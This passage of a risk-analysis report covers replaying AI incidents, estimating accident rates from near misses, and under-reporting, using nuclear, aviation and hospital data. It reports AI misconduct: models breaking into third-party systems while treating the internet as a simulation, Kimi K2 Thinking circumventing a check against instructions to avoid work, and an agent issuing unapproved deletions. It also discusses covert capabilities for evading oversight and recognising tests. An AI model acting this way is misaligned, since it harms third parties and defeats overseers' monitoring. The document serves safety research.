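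Models may also correctly suspect that a simulation is a test. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in every run where it took a severely harmful action. The models might behave better in the real world, but Mythos 5 and the research model also called the real internet a simulation and did real damage. Suspecting a test could instead make a model behave unusually well, which would make the replays too reassuring.

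### A protocol for replays

A developer has to prepare for replays before an incident happens. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why models misbehave, lists the full message history and a snapshot of the agent's files as the minimum to save. The developer should also keep the exact model version, its settings, and a list of the outside services the agent can reach. Even a model too dangerous to keep in use should remain available for replays.

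The next choice is where to restart. For the failed deletion, three points would answer different questions:

| Restart point | What the replays measure |
|---|---|
| The agent receives the task | How often it goes for the live database at all |
| Just before it sends the delete command | How often it checks or asks first |
| Just after the database rejects the command | How often it finds another way in |

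Only the last belongs in the earlier event tree, because that tree starts with a command the agent has already sent. The company should choose the points before it sees any results, or it could pick the one that makes the agent look best.

At each point, the company replays the unedited record in a sealed copy of its systems. It then makes one change at a time, alongside a neutral edit of about the same length. The most useful change here is to make the token valid. The first deletion then succeeds, and the company can see whether the agent notices its mistake, reports it, or goes on to delete the backups.

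A re-run can also vary some circumstances by degrees. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to submit a code change, but old errors kept triggering an automatic check. The model worked around the check in 13% of runs, against its instructions, and did so less often as the researchers left fewer errors to fix. This suggested that it was avoiding the work rather than misunderstanding the task. The company could similarly vary how much effort the agent needs to get a new token.

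The number of replays depends on how precise the answer has to be. These 95% ranges, for invented results, show how slowly precision improves:

| Replays | Times the agent stopped | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% to 16% |
| 20 | 1 | 1% to 24% |
| 200 | 11 | 3% to 10% |
| 1,000 | 55 | 4% to 7% |

Twenty replays can show that an outcome is not almost certain, but they can't rule out a 10% chance of disaster. Two hundred seems a reasonable start for most incidents. More replays of one record narrow the range only for that record, so after a few hundred, the company would usually learn more from a second restart point or another incident.

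Extra precision is also wasted on a branch that hardly affects the result, such as the agent's chance of getting a new token in the event tree. It is more useful for estimating how often the agent gets around a control that blocks 95% of first attempts. If the agent got around the block in 40 of 200 replays, the true rate would probably be between 15% and 26%. Between 19% and 30% of commands would then eventually get through, and more replays would be worth running to narrow that range.

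The company should set the replay lengths in advance and make some much longer than the rest. If the agent stops at the same rate late in the long runs as it does early on, the company can reasonably treat the stretches as independent. If nearly all the stops come early, the company should assume that an agent that doesn't stop early will continue until something else ends the run.

The results should include the number of runs behind each percentage, every edit to the record, and which systems were simulated. A person should grade a sample of the runs without seeing the AI grader's grades, and the company should publish how often the two disagreed. The company should also report separate results for runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. If those results differ sharply from the rest, neither figure is a reliable estimate of what the agent would do in normal use.

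Outsiders need access to both the model and the record to check replays. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 record so that others could analyse it. In July it discussed also giving METR access to run the models, which would let METR choose its own restart points. In September it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents.

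## Updating a risk estimate after a near miss

Replays, event trees and scores all describe a single event. The company also has to decide what the failed deletion implies about the risk of future incidents. A near miss can raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on what prevented the harm.

One near miss can reveal both strengths and weaknesses in a system's defences. The tsunami of March 2011 that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant also flooded the nearby Fukushima Daini plant. Only one of Daini's four external power lines survived, but the operators kept control and no reactor core was damaged. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) call this a true near miss and credit the operators' outstanding work. After such an event, an analyst should have more confidence in the operators and less in the plant's flood protection.

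### One safeguard, two opposite updates

Suppose that before the incident, the company believed its approval step would catch 90% of dangerous commands. It also has to state how firmly it believed this, because an estimate based on ten trials should change more after a new result than one based on a thousand. A beta distribution represents both. It spreads probability over every reliability from 0% to 100%, and its two parameters work like counts of past successes and failures. Beta(9, 1) acts like nine successes and one failure, so its average reliability is 90%. This belief is loosely held, with a 95% chance that the true failure rate is between 0.3% and 34%.

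Each new trial adds one to the matching count. Starting from Beta($a$, $b$), after $s$ more successes and $f$ more failures,

$$\text{expected failure rate} = \frac{b + f}{a + b + s + f}$$

A trial here is any dangerous command that should have gone to a person for approval. If someone has switched off the approval step, the trial counts as a failure.

| What stopped the command | Updated belief | Expected failure rate |
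|---|---|---|
| (Before the event) | Beta(9, 1) | 10% |
| The approval step | Beta(10, 1) | 9.1% |
| The expired token, with the approval step off | Beta(9, 2) | 18.2% |

No records are lost in either case, but the estimate ends up twice as high after the failure as after the success. The failure raises the estimate nine times as much as the success lowers it. The company expected nine successes for every failure, so the small falls and the large rises should average out to no change.

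Errors stop averaging out if the company treats every harmless ending as a success. Suppose chance stops ten commands in a row while the approval step is off. The correct estimate of the step's failure rate is 11/20, or 55%. A company that recorded "access controls worked" each time and credited the approval step would estimate 1/20, or 5%. If the logs don't show what stopped a command, the analyst can weight the two estimates by how likely each explanation is. If both are equally likely, the estimate after a single event is 13.6%.

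A firmer starting belief changes less after one failure. Beta(90, 10) has the same 90% average, but one failure raises the estimated failure rate only from 10% to 10.9%. The company should check what its hundred trials measured. If they all tested whether a person notices a dangerous command when asked to approve it, they don't show how often somebody turns the approval step off. Those are separate failure rates, and the incident is evidence only about the second, for which the company may have hardly any data.

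If the company makes the step impossible to switch off, the old failure becomes less relevant, but the estimate shouldn't return to 10% until someone has tested the repair.

### From events to an accident rate

An insurer or a board is usually more interested in how often to expect a serious loss than in how reliable one safeguard is. The event tree gave each unapproved delete command a 0.027 chance of ending in permanent loss of the records. Suppose the company counts ten such commands in two years, and none of them leads to permanent loss. The estimated accident rate is the sum of the conditional probabilities divided by the time:

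$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = \frac{10 \times 0.027}{2} = 0.135 \text{ per year}$$

That is about one permanent loss every seven years. The events can differ in seriousness, and one with a conditional probability of 0.1 adds as much to the total as ten with 0.01 each.

The alternative is to count accidents, of which there have been none. If losses occur independently at a steady average rate $\lambda$, a pattern called a Poisson process, the chance of a clean record over two years is $e^{-2\lambda}$. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

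$$e^{-2\lambda} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{2} \approx 1.5 \text{ per year}$$

So the company's clean record can't rule out a rate of three permanent losses every two years. The precursor estimate also has an upper limit, because ten events in two years could be an unusually low count. The same Poisson reasoning gives an upper limit of about 8.5 events a year, or 0.23 losses a year at 0.027 losses per event. To get a limit that low by counting losses alone, the company would need thirteen years without one.

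The precursor estimate is narrower because it splits the accident into a fairly common part and a rare part. The company has seen ten unapproved commands, so it can estimate their frequency directly. It estimates the rare part, in which the alarm and the backup both fail, from tests that it can repeat as often as it likes.

### What the tighter answer assumes

The extra precision depends on the 0.027 being right. If the alarm and the backup rely on the same storage system, each command has a 0.135 chance of ending in permanent loss. The estimated rate then rises to 0.675 a year and the upper limit to 1.1, not far below the 1.5 from the clean record alone.

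The clean record can still help check whether the safeguards are independent. Ten commands would all end without a permanent loss 76% of the time if they were, but only 23% of the time if the safeguards shared the weakness. A company that initially considered the two equally likely should now put the chance of a shared weakness at about 24%. It can also check the intermediate steps. The event tree implies that about nine of the ten commands met a valid token and that the alarm then failed two or three times. If expired tokens had stopped all ten commands, the tree's figure for tokens would almost certainly be wrong, because that figure implies only a one in ten billion chance of such a result.

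The sum leaves out accidents that happen without one of the counted events occurring first. For example, an intruder could delete the customer records, or an engineer could lose them while moving the database. The 0.135 includes neither possibility, whereas a count of accidents includes every accident, however it happened. A precursor estimate is therefore a lower bound on the total unless the company has accounted for the other routes separately. Unreported events also lower the estimate.

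The upper limit also assumes that the events are independent and that their rate is steady. If ten copies of one agent send the same bad command on the same afternoon, that is closer to one event than to ten. The total of 0.27 expected losses may still be correct, but the company has learned much less about how often such failures occur than it would have from ten independent events. The count also reflects the agent, permissions and workload of the past two years, so an upgrade halfway through would split the record into two shorter ones.

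### Counting the same accident twice

The NRC applies this sum to all US reactors. Its annual index adds up the conditional core damage probabilities of a year's precursors and divides by the number of reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). In *Results, Trends, and Insights from the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Hunter and Marksberry, 2004), NRC staff reported that the average index for 1993 to 2002 was within a factor of ten of the average from the plants' own risk studies, which put the yearly chance of core damage at about 6 in 100,000 per reactor.

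Hunter and Marksberry gave several reasons not to read the index as an accident rate. Gaps in the NRC's models and the omission of events too minor to qualify as precursors make it too low, while double counting can make it too high. The NRC therefore used the index mainly to follow trends.

An analyst can double count expected losses by treating the failure of each safeguard as a separate precursor. Suppose 100 commands delete live records, and after each one the staff check both the alarm and the backup. On average the alarm fails 30 times, the backup fails 10 times, and both fail 3 times, so the company should expect 3 permanent losses. If the analyst treats each alarm failure as a precursor and gives it a 0.1 probability of permanent loss, the chance that the backup fails too, the total is correctly 3. But if the analyst also treats each backup failure as a precursor and gives it a probability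 of 0.3, the chance that the alarm fails too, the total rises to 6 because each expected loss is counted twice.

Scoring real accidents causes a related error. In the same example, an analyst might give the three losses a probability of 1 each, since they happened, and score the 27 other alarm failures at 0.1 each. The total is 5.7, almost twice the right answer. Wheatley and colleagues object to the NRC's treatment of Three Mile Island on these grounds. The NRC gave that accident a conditional probability of 1, but the valve that stuck open could have closed, and the core might then have survived. A score of 1 is a fair record of what happened, but a sum that counts near misses as fractions of an accident also has to score each real accident below 1, to reflect the chance that it could have ended as a near miss.

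Choosing one point in the chain of events and scoring everything from there corrects both errors. In the example, that means counting only alarm failures, at 0.1 each, whatever followed. Likewise, the company's count of ten unapproved commands already reflects how often the approval step failed, so the company should not also raise the accident rate because the step's estimated failure rate rose to 18.2%. That figure belongs in a separate calculation that starts from all the dangerous commands the agent sends, approved or not.

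Even a correctly built index can depend on one event. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found serious damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, along with other faults. The NRC's preliminary estimate of the combined risk was 6 in 1,000. Spread over roughly a hundred US reactors, this finding adds about 6 in 100,000 to the year's index, as much as the average risk in the plants' own studies. A small change in the assumptions behind the estimate would change the index by more than all the year's minor precursors add to it.

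Counting precursors without weighting them avoids this problem but can hide a trend. From 1993 to 2002, the total number showed no significant trend, even though precursors with probabilities around one in 100,000 became significantly rarer and those around one in a million became more common. AI companies that encourage staff to report small problems may similarly record more incidents while their total risk falls.

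### How precursor estimates compare with real accidents

The best test of these estimates would be to compare them with later accidents, but there have been few. Wheatley and colleagues count five reactors with core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. That is about 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range of 1 to 10. If the true rate had always been one per 100,000 reactor-years, as the best plants' risk studies suggest, there would have been an 86% chance of no such accidents.

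That doesn't prove the studies wrong, because the worldwide figure mixes old reactors with new ones and good regulators with bad. Precursors give enough data to separate them. Wheatley and colleagues found that the US rate was high before Three Mile Island and fell about a hundredfold afterwards, which they attribute to the changes the NRC then required. They report that the NRC's own figure for 1969 to 1979 was 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, and that rates below 1 in 10,000 are now plausible.

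The US record since then is consistent with this, but it is a weak test. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without core damage. By the same calculation as for the company's two clean years, that rules out only rates above about 7 in 10,000. Confirming a rate below 1 in 10,000 from the accident record alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. The high estimate for the 1970s is also weak evidence, because the period it covers includes Three Mile Island.

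Japan is the more worrying case. Wheatley and colleagues grouped its reactors with those of South Korea and India, and found that without the events caused by extreme natural hazards, mainly in 2007 and 2011, the group's estimated rate would be similar to the American and western European rates. An analyst who relied on earlier precursors would probably have seen nothing unusual. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to convert INES ratings into probabilities for countries other than the United States. It still suggests that precursors are a better guide to weaknesses that produce many small failures than to a rare shock that defeats several protections at once.

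Fukushima also shows how much the estimated rate depends on whether events are independent. One tsunami damaged three cores. Counting them as one accident reduces the world total from five to three, and the rate from 3.3 to 2 per 10,000 reactor-years.

The precursors also revealed gaps in the risk models. Hunter and Marksberry found that about 20% of US precursors from 1994 to 2002 involved a starting event or type of failure that the plant's own study had not explicitly modelled. Wheatley and colleagues cite 30% for the NRC's models from 2000 to 2010. If a mature industry failed to anticipate that many of its near misses, an AI developer's first event trees will probably leave out a larger share. This is a good reason to record, along with each incident's score, what kind of event it was and whether anyone had predicted it.

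### What quiet weeks are worth

Anthropic publishes risk reports that rate the chance of catastrophe from its models in words, such as "very low". It doesn't calculate accident rates in them, but judging the ratings involves the same question of how much evidence of safety a period without serious harm provides.

The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. It put the risk of misaligned autonomous actions (ones contrary to what the developer intended) that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), partly because the models' capabilities were limited and partly because of experience with earlier models.

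Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, completed that March, agreed again, but added that METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

How much those weeks should count depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to cause a visible major incident during them. Suppose an evaluator gives a new model a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and thinks such a model would have a 90% chance of causing an incident like that within six weeks. Six weeks without one then reduce the evaluator's estimate from 5% to about 0.5%. If the chance of an incident were only 20%, the estimate would fall to about 4%.

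Several of the dangers in Anthropic's report might not show up within weeks, such as hidden weaknesses planted in code to help future models, or tampering with the data used to train them. The quiet period is therefore weak evidence about these dangers. It is better evidence about capabilities, because many users were trying to get as much out of the model as they could, and some of them would probably have noticed a dramatic new skill.

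METR needed that evidence because it thought Anthropic had provided little else to show what Opus 4.6 could not do. The main support was a small survey of employees, which METR didn't expect to reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests as artificial, and METR knew of milder misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

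Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine in January, and that the company found out only in August. METR's statement was still correct, because it was about public deployment and the break-in happened in an internal test. But anyone who had treated the absence of known incidents as evidence about the model's behaviour in general should have revised their estimate in September.

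### Anthropic's case in August 2026

By its next report, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in support of that rating, and only some of them concern inability. The most important is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight of them. Much of the rest follows from this. If models can't hide serious misbehaviour, Anthropic would probably have seen it, and the misbehaviour it has seen was not catastrophic. The report adds that earlier models with similar training had shown no severe misalignment across the board, and that the alignment tests would probably have detected it.

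Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably limit most kinds of harm. Its reasoning is that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of them where a monitor could see them, and that staff would respond after catching one. This is an argument from precursors, because it relies on visible failures happening before a disaster. It can be strong even if the monitor is mediocre. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of twenty attempts is 88%. The argument is much weaker if all the attempts exploit the same blind spot. It also depends on how staff respond. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert.

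Anthropic listed ways its conclusion could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, recognise tests more often, or change suddenly in ability or behaviour as they grow. It also reduced its confidence in one supporting argument because of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. An incident at another company deserves some weight, though usually less than one's own. A simple method is to count it as a fraction of a failure. Counting it as half a failure would raise the 10% failure rate from the start of this section to 14.3%.

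In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic had rated the risk correctly, but for different reasons. METR thought the risk had been low in July mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. It considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the monitoring look weaker to METR than the published evidence did.

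The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. So their agreement is more a judgement of Anthropic's argument than an independent measurement of the risk.

### Why estimates based on inability expire

Inability is a perfectly good reason to consider a model safe today. It may even be the best one, because it holds whatever the model would do if it had the chance. But it is also the least durable, as a rough breakdown of the risk with invented figures shows:

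| Case | Model attempts serious harm | Model is able to do it | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is low because of inability | 5% | 1% | 50% | 0.025% |
| Risk is low because of safeguards | 5% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| First case, with a more capable model | 5% | 40% | 50% | 1% |

The first two cases carry the same risk and would produce equally clean accident records. When a more capable model arrives, the risk in the first case rises fortyfold. In the second, it rises only if the new model is also better at getting past the safeguards, which is possible. If the safeguards then failed 5% of the time, the risk would be 0.25%, a quarter of the new risk in the first case.

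Limits on capability are also becoming harder to demonstrate. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. METR still believed the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

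METR had much greater access to Anthropic's data for another review that month, which covered a different part of the company's August report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research. If AI speeds up the development of its successors, a risk estimate based on what models cannot do will become outdated sooner. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that this possibility makes it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.

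A risk estimate should name the model it covers and the conditions under which it stops applying. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 did some of this by listing the claims that had to remain true for its conclusion to cover later models. METR suggested adding the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because another developer's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's.

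Near misses can help show when an estimate is out of date, since a failed attempt is evidence that a model will try. Suppose a company has ten recorded incidents in which an agent tried to get around a control and couldn't. In replays, the agent succeeds 2% of the time, so the ten incidents count as 0.2 expected breaches. The company then replays the same records with a new model, which succeeds half the time, and the total rises to 5. The new model may make such attempts less often. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, its newer models took severely harmful actions about 40% as often as Mythos 5 did. If the new model's attempts fell by the same proportion, the total would be 2, which is still ten times the old figure.

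## Allowing for incidents that nobody saw

The company's estimate of one permanent loss about every seven years depends on its count of ten unapproved delete commands in two years. If staff noticed only half of the commands, there were twenty, and the true rate of permanent loss is twice as high.

The commands that staff notice are also unlikely to be typical. When a deletion empties a live table, people complain within minutes, but a rejected command leaves only one line in a log. Anyone who reads that line may not think it worth reporting, because nothing happened. Reporting it also means telling a manager that somebody, perhaps a colleague or the person reporting, switched off the approval step.

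This selection can distort failure rates as well as counts. Suppose a control blocks 95 of every 100 dangerous commands, and staff notice all five that get through but only 19 of the 95 that are blocked. They then record 24 commands, five of them harmful, so the control appears to fail 21% of the time instead of 5%. Multiplying 24 by 21% still gives the right number of harmful commands, because the two errors cancel. But an analyst who multiplies 24 by the 5% failure rate from tests would expect only 1.2 harmful commands, about a quarter of the true number. Anyone who uses failure rates from tests therefore needs a count that includes the events nobody noticed.

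### How much goes unreported

Some of the best measurements of under-reporting come from studies of aircraft hitting birds and other animals. Airlines, airports and pilots report these "wildlife strikes" to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), mostly voluntarily. Earlier comparisons with airlines' and airports' own records, cited in *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1* (Dolbeer, 2009), suggested that the FAA received reports of about 20% of strikes in the 1990s.

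For 2004 to 2008, Dolbeer picked 27 airports with well-established wildlife programmes and assumed that they reported every strike. They reported 29.2 strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings. Other passenger airports in the same states reported 6.5, and those in the remaining states reported 7.1. If the true rate was 29.2 everywhere, the FAA received reports of 39% of all strikes at these airports. A later report estimated 42% for those years and 47% for 2009 to 2013, according to AINonline (2015).

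The 39% may be too low, because the 27 airports may have more birds. Those airports also reported 3.6 times as many damaging strikes as the other airports in their states, and damage is hard to overlook. If every airport reported all its damaging strikes, the 27 really had 3.6 times as many, and the others reported about 80% of their strikes, not 22%. The others' true reporting rate is probably between those two figures.

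Damage makes a report more likely. Passenger airports reported strikes at 23 times the rate of the smaller airports that serve private and business aircraft, but damaging strikes at only five times the rate. Dolbeer concluded that the smaller airports were much less likely to report harmless strikes.

Hospitals miss many events even when a patient is harmed. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), estimated that these systems captured only 14% of harm to patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. A newer HHS OIG study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, examined harm to patients discharged in October 2018. It also counted events that hospitals had detected through other surveillance, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

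The missing events went unreported mainly because of how staff defined harm. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and described them as known complications or side effects. Another 16% did not meet the hospital's reporting criteria, and several hospitals required a report only after serious injury or death. Fear of blame may matter more than the staff's answers suggest, since people have little reason to admit to it.

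An organization may record an event without reporting it to anyone outside. In the same sample, hospitals reported five of the 15 recorded events that federal or state rules required them to report (HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*).

An AI company has to measure its own rate rather than use any of these percentages. They vary widely with who reports and what counts as an event, and the hospital figures cover actual harm, which is probably easier to notice than a near miss.

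### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic began searching its test records for break-ins on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything. PyPI did catch one step of one attack, when its security systems automatically removed the malicious package.

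For its July search, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained the fourth incident, the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

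That is good evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain dozens more break-ins of the same kind. It doesn't mean that such incidents happen four times in 481 million runs, because most of those runs were nothing like a hacking test with an open internet connection. The scan also can't rule out incidents that left no sign of internet access or that happened when other organisations ran the models. The four incidents don't include one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

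Whether a search finds an incident also depends on what it looks for. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that only 1% of the model's reasoning in the January incident raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party, while 87% treated its targets as part of the exercise. A search for transcripts in which a model says it is attacking outsiders could easily have missed the incident.

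### Estimating the number missed

Two overlapping searches can give an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch more. If half of the later catch has marks, the original catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. For incidents,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

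where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that the two searches found, $m$ is the number that both found, and $\hat{N}$ is the estimated total.

Suppose staff reported the company's ten unapproved commands. The company then searches its database logs and finds twelve, including eight of the ten. The search found 80% of the reported commands, so if it found about the same share of all commands, the total is about 12 / 0.8 = 15. At 0.027 losses per command, the estimated accident rate rises from 0.135 to about 0.2 a year.

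For Anthropic, the July search found three incidents, and the wider scan found those three and one more. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that none are missing, but this estimate rests on only three shared incidents. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would still find all three from the July search about one time in eight. In that case, the four it found would imply a total of about eight.

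The formula also assumes the searches are independent, and these weren't. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wider scan, and it would presumably have fixed a scan that failed to find them. The complete overlap is therefore weak evidence that the scan would catch an unknown incident.

Incidents that neither search can detect distort the estimate even more. Both searches looked in Anthropic's records for signs of internet access, and both relied on AI. Suppose there were ten incidents, and six left no such sign. Both searches would miss all six, the overlap would look the same, and the estimate would still be four. If a share $b$ of incidents is invisible to both searches, the true total is $4/(1-b)$, and the overlap contains no information about $b$.

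Wildlife strikes show a milder form of the problem. Dolbeer compared the FAA's database with an aircraft engine manufacturer's list of birds sucked into its engines. The FAA had 43% of the manufacturer's cases from 1990 to 1994 and 83% of those from 2004 to 2008. In the later period, it received reports of an estimated 39% of all strikes. Strikes serious enough to be reported to the manufacturer are probably more likely to be reported to the FAA too, so the 83% can't be applied to strikes in general.

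A search of transcripts therefore works best alongside a source that misses incidents for different reasons, such as network records or reports from the organisations that an agent reached. Such reports would have added little in Anthropic's case. A company can also plant altered records among the real ones and see how many a search finds. If it finds 45 of 50, it catches about 90% of incidents like the planted ones, but the test can't cover kinds of incident that nobody has thought of.

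### Heinrich's ratio

Some safety managers assume a fixed ratio between minor events and serious ones so that they don't have to search for the missing events. The idea goes back to *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. Heinrich claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. If the ratio always held, a company could predict its disasters by counting its near misses, and prevent disasters by reducing near misses of any kind.

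Nobody can check the original figures because the records behind them are no longer available. Later data don't show a constant ratio. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* reports that the share of recorded strikes that caused damage fell from 18% in 1995 to 4% in 2024. Better reporting of harmless strikes explains some of the fall, but the ratio also differs between animals. In 2024, 41% of strikes involving Canada geese caused damage, about ten times the overall share.

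Reducing minor accidents doesn't necessarily prevent major ones either, since the two often have different causes. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and an independent panel later found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from such disasters. Fewer falls and cuts are weak evidence that a refinery's pressure systems are in good condition. Likewise, an AI company could halve its incident count by stopping agents from deleting test files, without changing the risk to its customer records.

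A narrower version of Heinrich's idea holds up, which is that near misses sharing a mechanism with a serious accident are usually more common than the accident and can help predict it. Among the 33 bird species that aircraft hit most often in 2024, each extra 100 grams of body weight added about one percentage point to the chance that a strike caused damage. Damage is therefore much easier to predict from the species hit than from the total number of strikes alone.

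An event tree gives a ratio of this narrower kind. For the failed deletion, the ratio is one permanent loss in about 37 unapproved commands. It applies only to one company's safeguards and changes whenever those safeguards change.

### More danger or better reporting

A rising count may mean that events have become more common or that people have become better at reporting them. At US passenger airports, reported wildlife strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings more than tripled between 2000 and 2024, from 12.7 to 41.3. The rate of damaging strikes barely changed, from 1.40 to 1.46, and the average weight of the birds struck fell by 64%. The FAA concludes that people now report many strikes with small birds that they used to ignore.

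The trend is less reassuring at smaller airports, where the rate of damaging strikes rose by 77%. Dolbeer (2011), in *Increasing trend of damaging bird strikes with aircraft outside the airport boundary*, suggests a way to test whether such a rise is real. Between the early 1990s and 2005–2009, damaging strikes on commercial aircraft above 500 feet rose from 2.6 to 4.3 per million arrivals and departures. Below 500 feet, where airports can drive birds away, the rate had been flat since the late 1990s. Better reporting should have raised both rates, so at least part of the rise at higher altitudes was probably real.

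An AI company can make similar checks:

| Check | If danger has risen | If reporting has improved |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events per task | Rise | Stay about the same |
| Share of reports that are trivial | Stays about the same | Rises |
| Events found in a random sample of transcripts | Rise | Stay about the same |

The random sample is the most useful of these, because harmful events may be too rare to show a trend. The company has to read the same number of transcripts in the same way each month, whether or not anyone has reported a problem.

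Public databases of AI incidents usually lack a measure of how much people use the systems, which makes the question harder. Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come from the media, with the collision reports that California requires by law. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. The database showed no incidents in 54% of the months and never more than four in a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month. Incidents in the database per million miles driven appeared to fall from 2020 to 2024, but the decline was small enough to be due to chance. The number of AI incidents in the news may rise in a given year just because more people used AI or more journalists wrote about it.

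### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

The extreme case of a missing record is a disaster that kills everyone who could have kept one. In *Anthropic shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that survivors underestimate the risk of such disasters because people can only observe a past that allowed them to exist, which will look safer than it was. ("Anthropic" here refers to how human existence affects what humans can observe, not to the company.)

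A simple example illustrates both the argument and the reply. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in each of 1,000 worlds and a 10% chance in each of another 1,000. In both groups, one catastrophe in ten leaves survivors.

| Outcome | High-risk worlds | Low-risk worlds |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 500 | 900 |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 50 | 10 |
| Catastrophe with no survivors | 450 | 90 |

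Of the 550 high-risk worlds that still have people in them, only 50, or 9%, have had a catastrophe. If those people took 9% as the risk, their estimate would be far too low because of this bias, which is called the anthropic shadow.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates from the historical record. Toby Crisford also argued against the effect in a 2022 post, which is listed on the EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* page. In the table, people who see no catastrophe in their past could be in any of 1,400 worlds, of which 900 are low-risk, so they should put the chance of being in a low-risk world at 64%. An observer on a safe planet who saw the same world escape catastrophe would also say 64%. If there was a catastrophe, both would put the chance of a high-risk world at 83%. Survivors in high-risk worlds do see fewer past catastrophes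 than the risk would suggest, but fewer high-risk worlds have survivors, and the two effects cancel.

The cancellation depends on letting people count their own survival as evidence. If they take survival as given, they compare only the surviving worlds, where 91% of high-risk histories and 99% of low-risk ones are clean. A clean history then raises the chance of a low-risk world only from 50% to 52%. Defenders of the shadow can argue for taking survival as given because nobody could have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example suggests that this isn't a good reason to ignore survival. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen fire has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though the prisoner could not have observed the other outcome.

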